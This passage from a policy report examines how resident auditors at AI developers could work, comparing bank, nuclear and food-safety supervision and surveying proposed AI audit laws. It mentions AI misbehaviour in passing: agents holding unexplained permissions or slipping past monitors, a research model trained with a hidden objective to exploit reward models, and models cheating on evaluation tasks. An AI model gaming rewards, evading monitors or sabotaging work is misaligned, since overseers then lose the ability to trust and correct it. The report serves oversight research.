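A resident auditor at an AI developer could miss a danger in the same way. One month a monitor keeps crashing, the next an agent has a permission nobody remembers granting, and each time an engineer has a plausible explanation. Someone who had seen the same pattern before an accident elsewhere would be more likely to connect the two problems.

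### Silicon Valley Bank: findings without a deadline

Federal Reserve supervisors recognised many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank. In November 2021, the Fed issued six findings on how the bank managed the risk of running short of cash. In May 2022, it criticised the board's oversight, the bank's risk management and its internal audit. That August, it lowered its rating of the bank's governance and began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an agreement in which a bank commits to specific repairs.

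The Federal Reserve had still not finished the memorandum seven months later. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and the bank failed the next day. It had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the official review. It concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not done enough to make the bank fix the ones they found. They had kept collecting evidence and seeking consensus, and recent policy had encouraged them to be less assertive. The GAO also found in a preliminary review that regulators had been too slow to escalate.

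Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors therefore made correct findings but were late to use their legal powers to compel changes. Faster action might not have saved the bank, because part of its trouble was a large holding of bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and the Federal Reserve issued no finding on how the bank modelled that risk until November 2022. But heavy withdrawals caused the bank's failure, and the 2021 findings had concerned its ability to survive them.

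An auditor at an AI company has less power than those supervisors and could face the same problem sooner. The company can accept every finding without objection, open a file for each, and still fix very little.

### The host's duty to respond

When the NRC formally cites a plant for breaking a rule, the operator normally has to reply in writing. The reply must explain the violation or dispute it, describe what the operator has done and will do to correct it, and name the date by which the plant will comply. An inspector can return on that date to see whether the operator has acted.

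Charnock and colleagues want something similar for AI. The developer would publish which recommendations it will adopt, with a plan and a timetable, and explain why it is declining any important ones. It would then report regularly on progress. Assessors could suggest how long each repair should take and check afterwards whether it worked.

Checking that a fix works is easy to neglect. The researchers in the summer's monitoring pilot, for example, never verified OpenAI's patches. A resident auditor could do so by repeating the original attack a week later. Following a management decision would be harder, even for METR at Anthropic. Reuters reported that METR's staff cannot see legally privileged information, so they may not see what company lawyers advised about a finding.

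A host that has a duty to respond should still be able to disagree, because some recommendations will be wrong and others will not be worth carrying out. The host's reasons matter most when it disagrees, because the auditor can test them.

### What the law adds

Illinois comes closest to requiring outside audits. Its SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues count among existing regulatory requirements, obliges large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules, including one to publish a safety framework. NPR wrote in the autumn that no law mandated third-party evaluations. Both accounts can be right, because an auditor could confirm that a company follows its framework without testing a model or judging whether the framework is adequate.

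Two California bills from the 2025–26 session are weaker. SB 813 would have the state recognise independent bodies that developers could invite to verify their models. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state but would not require anyone to hire one. Lawmakers finished that session on 31 August 2026, and any bills they had not passed lapsed. California's published statutes will show whether either bill became law.

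The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign its safety chapter to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. It makes exceptions, for example when a company has searched for a suitable evaluator and cannot find one. Signatories also give the EU's AI Office any available reports by these evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. The AI Act behind the code is binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models, including by restricting a model's sale.

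Nobody can enforce the White House accord's promise of an outside auditor or evaluator.

Several federal bills would go further. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) described the Great American AI Act, a June bill that would require audits twice a year. It would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, which could suspend the Illinois audit requirement. In July, lawmakers introduced part of the bill separately as the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported OpenAI's support.

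According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

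Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. Reuters, citing Politico, reported that under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

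| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside audit or evaluation | Publication | What could follow a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | State law | Yearly audit of compliance | Safety framework | Not reported |
| California SB 813 | Bill of the 2025–26 session | Voluntary verification | No general duty | Repairs as a condition of verification |
| California AB 1405 | Bill of the 2025–26 session | None required | No general duty | No duty on developers |
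| EU Code of Practice | In force for signatories | Required, with exceptions | Summaries in some cases | Enforcement under the AI Act |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Promised | Not reported | No legal consequence |
| Great American AI Act | Bill | Audits twice a year | Not reported | Not reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent audits | Transparency reports | Emergency order by the commerce secretary |
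| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | Periodic evaluation | Developers disclose test findings | Suspension by a federal judge |

None of these measures is known to require a resident auditor or a reply to each recommendation. A developer could meet the Illinois audit requirement with one visit a year.

Congress had not passed a federal AI law by December, and bills still pending when the old Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was unclear what form AI legislation would take.

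### Whether an auditor should be able to stop the work

The power to stop work would give the auditor leverage. A developer that can outlast any argument has little reason to settle one quickly, but it would take the auditor more seriously if the auditor could halt a training run immediately. Waiting for a board to act could also take too long, since a board might not meet for weeks and the attack on Hugging Face unfolded within days.

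Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) accepts that there should ultimately be a way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and it sets out several options. In one, a government agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases, but only for listed violations and, if lawmakers wished, only through a court. The violations would include an independent evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk and a company's failure to give the evaluator enough time or access. A company that offered a few days with a model when the evaluator needed a month would therefore risk a penalty.

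The draft bill sets a higher bar, allowing the government to block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who objected that the proposal would make blocking a dangerous system extremely hard. The Davis-Besse case supports his objection. NRC managers who wanted proof of danger let a reactor keep running with a hole in its lid, and requiring an "imminent" risk would encourage officials to wait in the same way.

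A lower bar for stopping work would produce more mistakes. Suppose an auditor considers 200 concerns a year, of which two are truly dangerous. If the auditor catches both and wrongly stops work over 1% of the other 198, about two of the four stoppages will be mistaken. At an error rate of 5%, about ten of the 12 will be. If each stoppage cost the developer $5 million, the ten mistakes would cost $50 million. That would be worth paying if the other two stoppages prevented a disaster on the scale in Anthropic's draft, but not if the company's own staff would have caught both dangers anyway.

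Someone would also have to bear the liability. American law largely shields federal inspectors from personal lawsuits over their official decisions. A nonprofit with the power to halt training runs could face a claim it could not pay if it halted one wrongly, and it might also face a claim if it didn't halt one and an accident followed. Charnock and colleagues propose contractual protection for assessors who test systems and report findings in good faith, but assessors who could also halt a run would need broader protection.

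Staff might also treat the auditor's silence as permission. The US Department of Agriculture overhauled meat inspection in 1996 partly because some plants had come to rely on inspectors to find faults the plants should have found themselves. When Anthropic hired Accenture, it wrote that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". That would be harder to maintain if an outsider decided each day whether work could continue.

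The power can also have little effect in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology commented on a framework under which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate each model before release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as the center had the staff and tools to keep up.

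A stop power would not have helped much in the two disasters either. The residents at Davis-Besse would not have used it, because they did not recognise the danger, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors belonged to an agency that already had strong powers. A stop power would help most when an auditor sees a danger clearly, the host disagrees, and waiting could be disastrous.

A short hold would fit that situation better than a general veto. The auditor could pause one run or release for, say, 72 hours while the board or a government agency decided whether to extend the pause. The developer could also agree in advance to stop under certain conditions, as a reactor operator must under its licence. It might, for instance, suspend its most capable internal agents whenever their monitor fails. The auditor would then only have to show that the monitor had failed, which is much easier than showing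 that a catastrophe is imminent.

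## How much assessors differ when they judge the same thing

A developer that delays a release because of an auditor's finding is relying on one team's judgement. Another team with the same access might have missed the problem or judged it minor. Researchers have measured such differences among nuclear inspectors, bank examiners and food-safety inspectors, but there is much less evidence from AI.

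### What a count of findings leaves out

The number of findings in a report depends on the assessor as well as the site:

findings = problems present × share of them detected.

An auditor who reports eight weaknesses in a company's monitoring may have caught 80% of ten weaknesses and missed two, or caught 20% of 40 and missed 32. The report looks the same either way. If next year's report lists only four, the company may have fixed half its problems, or a less thorough auditor may have taken over.

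Assessors can also differ in how strict they are. Two auditors who notice the same weakness may disagree about whether it is serious enough to record, so a long report can come from either a strict auditor or an observant one. Judgments also vary randomly, and the same auditor might reach a different conclusion on a different day.

### Separating the assessor from the site

Managers may send their toughest assessors to the worst sites, so differences in assessors' average number of findings may partly reflect the sites. If managers assign sites at random instead, each assessor gets a similar mix of good and bad sites over many assignments, and lasting differences between their averages must come from the assessors.

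Having two assessors take turns at the same site on a fixed timetable works similarly, because the site's condition can't affect whose turn it is. A researcher can then compare their ratings of the site over the years.

A third method is to repeat the inspection before the site has had time to change, as the back-checks did in Gujarat. When both assessors list individual problems, the overlap between their lists helps to estimate how many problems exist. If assessor A finds a problems, assessor B finds b, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

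a × b ÷ m.

Suppose two assessors examine the same thing and each finds eight problems. The total number of problems can be estimated by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of problems that appear on both lists. If there are ten problems and each assessor detects 80% of them, about 6.4 will appear on both lists on average, and the estimate is 8 × 8 ÷ 6.4 = 10. If there are 40 problems and each assessor detects 20%, the average overlap is only 1.6, and the estimate is 40. A reader with only one of the reports couldn't tell these two situations apart. The method assumes that the assessors work independently and that all problems are equally easy to find. In practice, both assessors tend to find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

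Repeat inspections are expensive, so Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used a statistical method called detection-controlled estimation to correct for what inspectors missed. It models separately how often a plant breaks the rules and how likely an inspector is to notice. Feinstein applied it to more than 1,000 NRC inspections and allowed for violations that persist from one inspection to the next.

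A small invented example shows what such a model can recover.

| | Findings at plant 1 | Findings at plant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector A | 8 | 4 |
| Inspector B | 4 | 2 |

If inspector A finds eight violations at plant 1 and four at plant 2, while inspector B finds four and two, then A probably detects twice as large a share of violations as B, and plant 1 probably has twice as many violations as plant 2. But the counts don't show how many violations either inspector missed. A could be detecting 80% and B 40% of ten violations at plant 1, or A 40% and B 20% of 20 violations there, and the counts fit both equally well. To choose between these, a researcher needs further assumptions about what affects violations and what affects detection, and the answer is reliable only if those assumptions are.

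Feinstein used his models to study how detection rates varied among inspectors, rank plants by their tendency to break rules, and relate undetected violations to abnormal events at the plants. Undetected violations can't be observed directly, so comparing the estimates with later events is a useful check on the model. The NRC has since replaced the inspection process he studied, so his paper is a better guide to the method than to how much today's inspectors differ.

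### The assessor's share of a rating

When assessors give ratings, a researcher can split each one into parts:

rating = overall average + site effect + assessor effect + residual.

The site effect is how far the site's usual rating is above or below the average. The assessor effect is how much higher or lower this assessor rates sites than the average assessor would rate the same ones. The residual is whatever is left, including real changes at the site and the assessor's reaction to something unusual about it.

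If the assignment of assessors has nothing to do with the condition of the sites, and the residual is unrelated to either, the variances add up:

Var(rating) = Var(site) + Var(assessor) + Var(residual).

Dividing Var(assessor) by Var(rating) gives the assessors' share of the variance. The square root of Var(assessor) is the standard deviation among assessors, which shows how far a typical assessor is from the average in rating points. The two measures can give very different impressions. If the standard deviation among assessors is a fifth of the standard deviation of all ratings, assessors account for only a twenty-fifth of the variance.

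Assessors can disagree even when the assessor effect is small. An auditor who is harsh about monitoring and lenient about security could have an average effect of zero and still disagree with colleagues on nearly every report. That disagreement would appear in the residual.

### The NRC's four regions

GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013) compared the findings of the NRC's four regional offices from 2000 to 2012. In the table, lower-level findings are green findings and the least severe class of violation, and higher-level findings are everything more serious.

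| Region | Lower-level findings per reactor | Lower-level findings per 1,000 inspection hours | Higher-level findings per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 96.8 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Southeast | 57.1 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Midwest | 131.2 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| West | 153.6 | 8.1 | 2.2 |

The western office recorded 2.7 times as many lower-level findings per reactor as the southeastern office. Longer inspections explain only a little of this difference, since the western office still recorded 2.3 times as many per inspection hour. The GAO reported a gap of more than 3.5 times because it divided the hourly rate by the number of reactors. Total hours already reflect how many reactors a region has, so dividing again makes the southeastern office, which has the most reactors, look more lenient than it was.

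NRC officials suggested several other explanations, including that older reactors might have more faults and that reactors under increased oversight get more scrutiny. But southeastern reactors were older, having run for an average of 33.4 years compared with 28.3 in the West, and the Southeast had more reactors under increased oversight than the West in 36 of the 48 quarters the GAO examined.

Ownership is a more plausible explanation for the gap. In the Southeast, 94% of reactors belonged to companies that ran several plants, compared with 24% in the West. Such companies can respond to a finding at one plant by making improvements at all of them. The GAO could not test whether maintenance was worse in the West because the data were not readily available. Some of the gap may therefore reflect real differences between plants.

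The higher-level findings suggest that much of the gap does not reflect worse performance at western plants. If those plants were 2.7 times worse in general, they should also have had many more serious findings than southeastern plants, but they had only slightly more. Most likely, the western office recorded small problems that the southeastern office let pass. Some NRC officials, including resident inspectors in the West, believed their region was more aggressive. They also said that some managers differed over what counted as more than minor. This comparison isn't conclusive, because headquarters helps review serious findings, which would make the regions look more alike.

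Part of the difference may come from how regional offices count findings, since they could combine several issues into one finding or report each separately. Their counts could then differ even if they agreed about the plant.

After the GAO's report, the NRC ran a tabletop exercise in which staff from headquarters and all four regions identified and rated the deficiencies in the same problems. The GAO recorded in its follow-up that the NRC's analysis in December 2014 confirmed regional differences in how staff applied some of the guidance. An exercise like this gives everyone the same facts, so it is a good way to reveal differences in how they rate severity, but it can't show whether an inspector walking through a plant would have noticed the problem.

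People disagreed about which regions had the better record. Plant managers told the GAO that long lists of minor findings could divert limited resources to issues of very low risk. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, was worried about the regions with short lists. He told CBS News that tolerating minor problems makes major ones more likely. The counts don't show which regions did better, because nobody knows how many problems each plant had.

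Assessors can also be right to rate similar problems differently. NRC officials described two similar faults that disabled auxiliary feedwater pumps at two plants. One finding was green and the other white because the faults affected each plant's safety differently. Two AI companies with the same gap in their monitors might deserve different ratings if one of them has better containment.

### Federal and state bank examiners

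American bank supervision provides a cleaner comparison because two regulators take turns examining the same bank. Under a system called CAMELS, examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on six components: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also give it an overall rating on the same scale. A rating of 3 or higher brings much stricter supervision.

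Since the mid-1990s, federal and state regulators have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, with an examination every 12 or 18 months. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) used this schedule to compare the two in *Inconsistent Regulators*. A bank could not choose which regulator examined it in a given year, and its condition did not affect whose turn it was.

Federal examiners were consistently stricter than state examiners. In the paper's 2013 manuscript, which covers 1996 to 2010, they made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades. Banks' average rating therefore tended to worsen after a federal examination and partly recover after a state one.

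Switching from a state to a federal regulator worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the standard deviation of that bank's ratings over time. This may understate the difference between the regulators, because some banks seem to have tidied up their accounts before the federal examiners arrived.

The gap was largest for management, the component that leaves the most room for judgement, which suggests that federal and state examiners differed in strictness. But banks also reported more overdue loans under federal supervision. Federal examiners may have found overdue loans that state examiners missed, or made banks admit to problems that both had seen.

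Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues also looked at what happened to the banks, because a stricter rating is not necessarily a more accurate one. Banks failed at higher rates in states with relatively lenient regulators, and a bank that was treated more leniently was more likely to end up in severe distress. This suggests that the lenient ratings were often wrong and delayed efforts to fix the banks' problems, although lenient states could have differed in other ways. State regulators were most lenient where local unemployment was high, and shortages of money and skilled staff also contributed. The researchers found no support for the theory that state officials were lenient because they hoped to get jobs at banks.

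### Individual bank examiners

Individual examiners could differ much more than their agencies do. In *Noisy Experts?*, Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) studied 13,020 bank examinations by 2,272 lead examiners from 1998 to early 2020. They predicted each bank's rating from its financial figures, its state and the date, then measured how far the examiner's rating was from the prediction. Examiners rotated among the banks in their area, so one whose ratings were consistently worse than predicted was probably strict rather than unlucky in which banks they examined.

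The standard deviation among examiners was 0.16 points. Each examiner had only about six examinations, so chance exaggerated the differences between them, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 0.135. The standard deviation was 0.66 across all ratings and 0.48 within the same bank over time.

| Source of variation | Calculation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between banks | (0.66² − 0.48²) ÷ 0.66² | 47% |
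| Differences between examiners | 0.135² ÷ 0.66² | 4% |
| Everything else, including real changes at banks | The remainder | 49% |

Even with an examiner share of only 4%, a slightly strict examiner can push a bank into a different category, because ratings are whole numbers and most banks are close to 2. In the researchers' simulations, a healthy bank that should receive a 2 had a 4.2% chance at each examination of getting a 3 or worse because of who examined it, and a 5% chance of getting a 1, which would bring too little supervision. These errors don't cancel out, because excessive strictness at one bank doesn't fix neglected problems at another.

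The examiner also affected how banks behaved. When a strict examiner gave a bank a rating one point worse than it would otherwise have received, the bank's main capital ratio rose within a year by about 24% of the typical bank's level, and its lending grew much more slowly.

Federal examiners in this sample gave ratings only 0.07 points higher on average than state examiners. Examiners within each agency differed from one another about as much as examiners did overall, so an examiner's agency is a fairly poor guide to how strict they will be.

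Even examiners who agree on every component rating can give a bank different overall ratings. The study found that examiners gave management about half the weight in the overall rating, but that individuals used different weights. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed, for example, its examiners rated management 3, every other component 2, and the bank overall 3. If examiners simply rounded a weighted average, one who gave management 60% of the weight would get 2.6 and also rate the bank 3, but one who gave it 40% would get 2.4 and rate the bank 2.

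Two assessors might agree that an AI developer has strong containment and weak monitoring but reach different overall judgements of the developer.

The part of a rating that the financial figures could not predict helped to forecast which banks would deteriorate, so some of what looks like noise evidently reflects things examiners noticed that were not in the accounts. However, examiners who departed furthest from the predictions were no better at forecasting than their colleagues. The revised version of the paper, *Weighted Noise*, adds that examiners treated even relatively objective components of a rating as matters of judgement.

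The study omits the largest American banks because they don't have a regular rotation of examiners. Those are also the banks most likely to have resident examiners. The 4% figure therefore describes examiners who visit a bank and leave. Differences between resident examiners could be larger or smaller.

### The same inspector at different times

An inspector can also be inconsistent from one visit to the next. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel used thousands of food-safety inspections to test whether the number of violations an inspector recorded depended on where the inspector had just been and how the working day was going.

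Inspectors recorded more violations in a kitchen when the previous one they visited had worse compliance or a worsening record, apparently because that visit had made them more alert or less forgiving. They recorded fewer violations the more hours they had already spent inspecting that day, and when a visit was likely to make them finish later than usual.

Many inspections could have been affected in these ways, since the data included 5,328 first inspections of the day and 3,618 second ones, according to the study's online supplement. The researchers estimated that inspectors would report 11% more violations if the effect of a bad previous visit doubled and the effects of the working day disappeared.

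An auditor resident at an AI company may read hundreds of agent transcripts in a day. A mildly deceptive transcript could look worse after a harmless batch, or better after a shocking one, and the auditor's attention will fade by evening. If AI agents do the reading, they won't rush to finish at the end of the day, but the order of the transcripts may still affect their summaries.

### Severity, detection and noise

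The table compares the differences these studies measured. The last column is an interpretation, because most of the designs can't fully separate the three kinds of difference.

| Who differed | How the study compared them | Size of the difference | Likeliest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC regions | Findings per inspection hour | 2.3 times as many lower-level findings in the West as in the Southeast | Severity, plus real differences between plants |
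| Federal and state bank regulators | Alternating examinations of the same bank | About a third of the standard deviation within a bank | Severity, with some detection |
| Individual bank examiners | Rotation among banks in the same area | Standard deviation of 0.135 points on a five-point scale | Severity, including the weight given to each component |
| Food inspectors at different times | The inspector's previous visit and working day | 11% more violations under a better pattern of attention | Detection and noise |

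Other tests can each isolate one kind of difference. Giving several assessors the same written case shows how they differ in severity, since they all have the same facts. Giving one assessor the same case again after a few months measures noise, provided the assessor has forgotten the first answer. Researchers can measure detection by planting a fault and seeing who finds it, which is difficult at a nuclear plant but can be done with an AI model.

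### The model with a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers and outside colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training. The model learned to do whatever it believed these programs would rate highly, including things its training had never directly rewarded. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained.

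Three teams, all with access to the model's weights and training data, found the objective. Their techniques included searching the training data, provoking the model into revealing behaviour, and examining its internal workings. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

Access probably made the difference, since the training data contained direct clues, but the experiment is too small to establish this. If one of four equally capable teams was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with less access.

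The three successes are also too few to show that a team with full access will nearly always find the objective. If each such team had only a 37% chance, all three would still succeed about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so the result is compatible with a success rate anywhere from roughly 37% to 100%.

The teams also had an easier task than a resident auditor. They had one model to investigate and good reason to suspect that something was wrong with it. A resident has to decide which of many models and systems deserve attention, some of which will have nothing wrong with them. The teams did not have to rate how dangerous the objective was, so the exercise provides no evidence about how much assessors differ when they rate severity.

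### One model, 11 hours or 270

Assessors can also disagree because they follow different scoring rules. METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

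When a model finds a way around a test, the attempt can be counted as a failure because the model did not do the task as intended, which gives a low estimate. There is also some reason to count it as a success, which gives a high estimate, because finding a way around a test is a real and possibly dangerous skill. METR did not consider the estimates robust.

The highest figure is more than 24 times the lowest, although the same organisation was scoring the same model. Two evaluators using different rules could therefore publish very different numbers while agreeing on what the model did. Each might also get the same result every time it repeated its analysis, so a check for random noise would not reveal a problem.

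### Joint tests by government institutes

Two government institutes tested the same model on different cybersecurity challenges and got different results for how it compared with other models. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes published the results in December 2024 in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. On the American institute's 40 public challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best of the older comparison models solved 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, most of them private. On those it rated "cybersecurity apprentice" level, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model solved 46%.

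o1 therefore did better than the older models in one institute's results and worse in the other's. The institutes set different challenges, so this doesn't show that either was wrong or stricter. Using different tests was a sensible way to learn more about the model, but it made it impossible to estimate how much the results depended on the assessor.

An international network of these institutes has since run joint exercises in which several countries test the same models. Its 2025 exercise on AI agents focused more on how to run such tests than on the models' scores. Such exercises can show how much small choices about settings and scoring affect a result, but they show little about how much institutes would disagree if each planned its own investigation and rated what it found.

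### No two resident teams have judged the same developer

No study has compared independent assessments of the same AI developer by two resident teams, so it is unknown how much the results depend on who does the assessing.

OpenAI has several assessors, but they are working on different questions under different terms. If Apollo reports a serious problem and Transluce does not, the most likely reason is that they examined different things.

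OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run may offer the best chance to compare assessors there, because METR and Apollo are both due to examine it. They could reach different conclusions about whether training encouraged the model to work against its developers. But METR can set its own priorities within the run, while Apollo has specific claims to test, so readers would need to know which records each had read before attributing a difference to judgement. At Anthropic, METR and Accenture may both assess alignment, but the companies have not said whether the two will cover the same systems or have the same access.

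The bank studies suggest that AI assessors could differ widely. Bank examiners have a common rating scale and at least a year of training on the job, and they still disagree often enough to change how regulators treat a bank. AI assessors have no common scale, and their most important questions are more like judging a bank's management than checking its capital.

On the other hand, AI assessors come from a small field and often share methods. METR took part in all three assessments completed by early December. If two teams have learned the same techniques from the same people, they may agree because they miss the same things. Their lists of weaknesses would then be nearly identical, and the overlap formula would underestimate how many others remained.

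Even a deliberate experiment would give only a rough answer at first. Suppose two teams independently rated the same five developers on a common scale, and a researcher used the five differences in ratings to estimate the standard deviation between teams. Under standard assumptions, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. If the estimate were half a grade, the true figure could plausibly be from about a third of a grade, which would rarely matter, to more than a full grade.

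## Ways to make assessments more consistent

Missed faults, differences in severity and random noise need different remedies. More training won't fix inconsistent results from two teams that score cheating by different rules. A better rulebook could, but it wouldn't help an auditor who missed a fault because they never opened the right log.

### Common criteria

Written criteria mainly reduce differences in how severely assessors judge. METR's estimates for one model ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. Evaluators who agreed on a rule for this could at least compare their figures. The Frontier Model Forum thinks the lack of technical standards for testing frontier models makes assessors' results difficult to compare. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from a network of nine countries and the European Union, is an early attempt at shared guidance.

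Auditors can still interpret the same criteria differently. Inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission all work from one manual, but the agency's regions applied parts of it differently. A rating scale for AI audits would start with far fewer past cases to illustrate it.

Assessors can also agree on a bad measure. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that trust in a method should rest on evidence about what it can measure, not just on how many people use it. They would separate the criteria that evaluators can already measure reliably from those they can't, and have evaluators disclose when no reliable method exists. Evaluators can probably already measure the share of agent activity that a monitor covers. They can't reliably measure the chance that an agent will attempt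 sabotage, so a common scale could make their estimates of it match without making them accurate.

### Qualification and shared cases

New NRC inspectors often take about two years to qualify fully. Under the agency's Inspection Manual Chapter 1245, they first study the regulations, accompany qualified inspectors and earn a basic certification, which lets them carry out limited inspections under supervision. They then take courses in reactor technology and do more inspections alongside experienced staff. A board examines them orally before they are fully qualified.

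Supervised practice can help trainees find problems and judge their severity, because they see what an experienced inspector notices and hear why it matters. Evidence that it improves consistency is mixed. Factory auditors with more training reported more violations, but bank examiners train for a long time and still disagree. Training can also pass on differences between offices, since someone who learns the job in a lenient office will probably learn to be lenient.

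Assessors can become more consistent by judging the same cases and comparing their answers, which is called calibration. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial among food inspectors in and around Seattle, which Daniel Ho described in *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017). For about four months, half of the inspectors spent some of their time visiting restaurants in pairs. The two inspectors recorded violations separately, then discussed their differences. They disagreed 60% of the time, even though they had seen identical conditions. The health department used these disagreements to write clearer guidance. In their ordinary solo inspections, the inspectors in the trial group went on to record 17–19% more violations than the others, and they appeared to differ less from one another.

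The trial combined joint visits, discussion and new guidance, so it can't show which of these helped most. But it is stronger evidence for calibration than the NRC's tabletop exercise, because it measured what inspectors did afterwards on their own.

Assessors could calibrate their judgments every month by rating the same redacted cases from finished assessments, such as the monitoring exploit and the Codex flaw at OpenAI. They should write down their ratings before discussing the cases, because otherwise the group may adopt the opinion of its most senior member.

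According to Kalkar and colleagues, neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. They propose a professional credential that evaluators would have to renew. Singapore has begun to accredit outside testing companies through a programme announced in May, which is also meant to help companies that deploy AI find competent testers (AI Verify Foundation, *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026*, 2026). Testing for those companies is a different job from auditing a frontier developer from inside.

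### Second readers and the limits of averaging

A second assessor can rate the same evidence without seeing the first rating. Averaging the two ratings reduces random error, but less if the two assessors tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose each assessor's rating equals the correct rating plus an error with an average of zero and variance σ². Let r be the correlation between the two errors. The error in the average then has variance

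(σ² + σ² + 2rσ²) ÷ 4 = σ² × (1 + r)/2.

If two assessors' errors are independent, the correlation between them, r, is zero, and averaging the two grades halves the error variance. If the assessors rely on the same method or evidence and r is 0.6, averaging reduces the variance only to 80% of the original. For example, if each assessor's errors have a standard deviation of half a grade, averaging would reduce it to 0.35 of a grade when the errors are independent and to 0.45 when r is 0.6.

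With n assessors, the fraction of the variance that remains is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

| Error correlation, r | Two assessors | Five assessors | Very many assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | Close to 0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 44% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 92% | 90% |

Averaging the ratings of two independent assessors gives a more accurate result than averaging those of any number of assessors whose errors correlate at 0.6. A second reader should come from another organisation if possible, start from the raw evidence, and choose which records to read. Reading the first assessor's draft beforehand would make their errors more correlated. Calibration makes each assessor's errors smaller but may make the remaining errors more alike. If every assessor is too lenient by half a grade, the average of their ratings will be too lenient by the same amount.

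Assessors should merge their lists of faults rather than average their results. If one assessor finds a way for agents to avoid the monitor and the other doesn't, the flaw still exists, and averaging would understate it. If each assessor independently finds half of the faults, together they will find three-quarters on average, but if they use identical methods they may still find only half. A merged list also contains both assessors' false alarms, so someone has to verify each item.

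### Back-checks and panels

Back-checks, in which a second assessor repeats the first one's check, catch missed faults and careless work. They were part of a package of reforms that made auditors in Gujarat more truthful in the 2013 trial, though the trial could not isolate their effect. At an AI developer, the monitor might have changed by the time the second assessor arrived. The developer would need to save the settings and logs from the day of the first check, so that a repair to the monitor isn't mistaken for a difference between assessors.

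A panel mainly reduces differences in severity ratings, because its members can compare a proposed rating with similar cases elsewhere. The NRC's regions differed much less in their serious findings, which go before a panel, than in their minor ones. Panel review may explain the smaller difference, but other factors could too.

A panel can only consider the faults that an assessor brings to it. Its members also usually hear the same presentation, so their errors may be highly correlated. A panel of five could then be little better than one person. Members could reduce this correlation by each reading the evidence and submitting a rating before they meet. The panel would also need a deadline, since the search for consensus delayed action at Silicon Valley Bank.

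### Inspecting the auditors

Someone also has to check that auditors do their work properly. For auditors of American listed companies, this is the job of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Every year the board inspects audit firms with 100 or more listed clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors examine some of each firm's audits, choosing most because they look risky and some at random.

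The PCAOB's best-known measure is the Part I.A deficiency, which means an auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The company's accounts may still be correct, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte.

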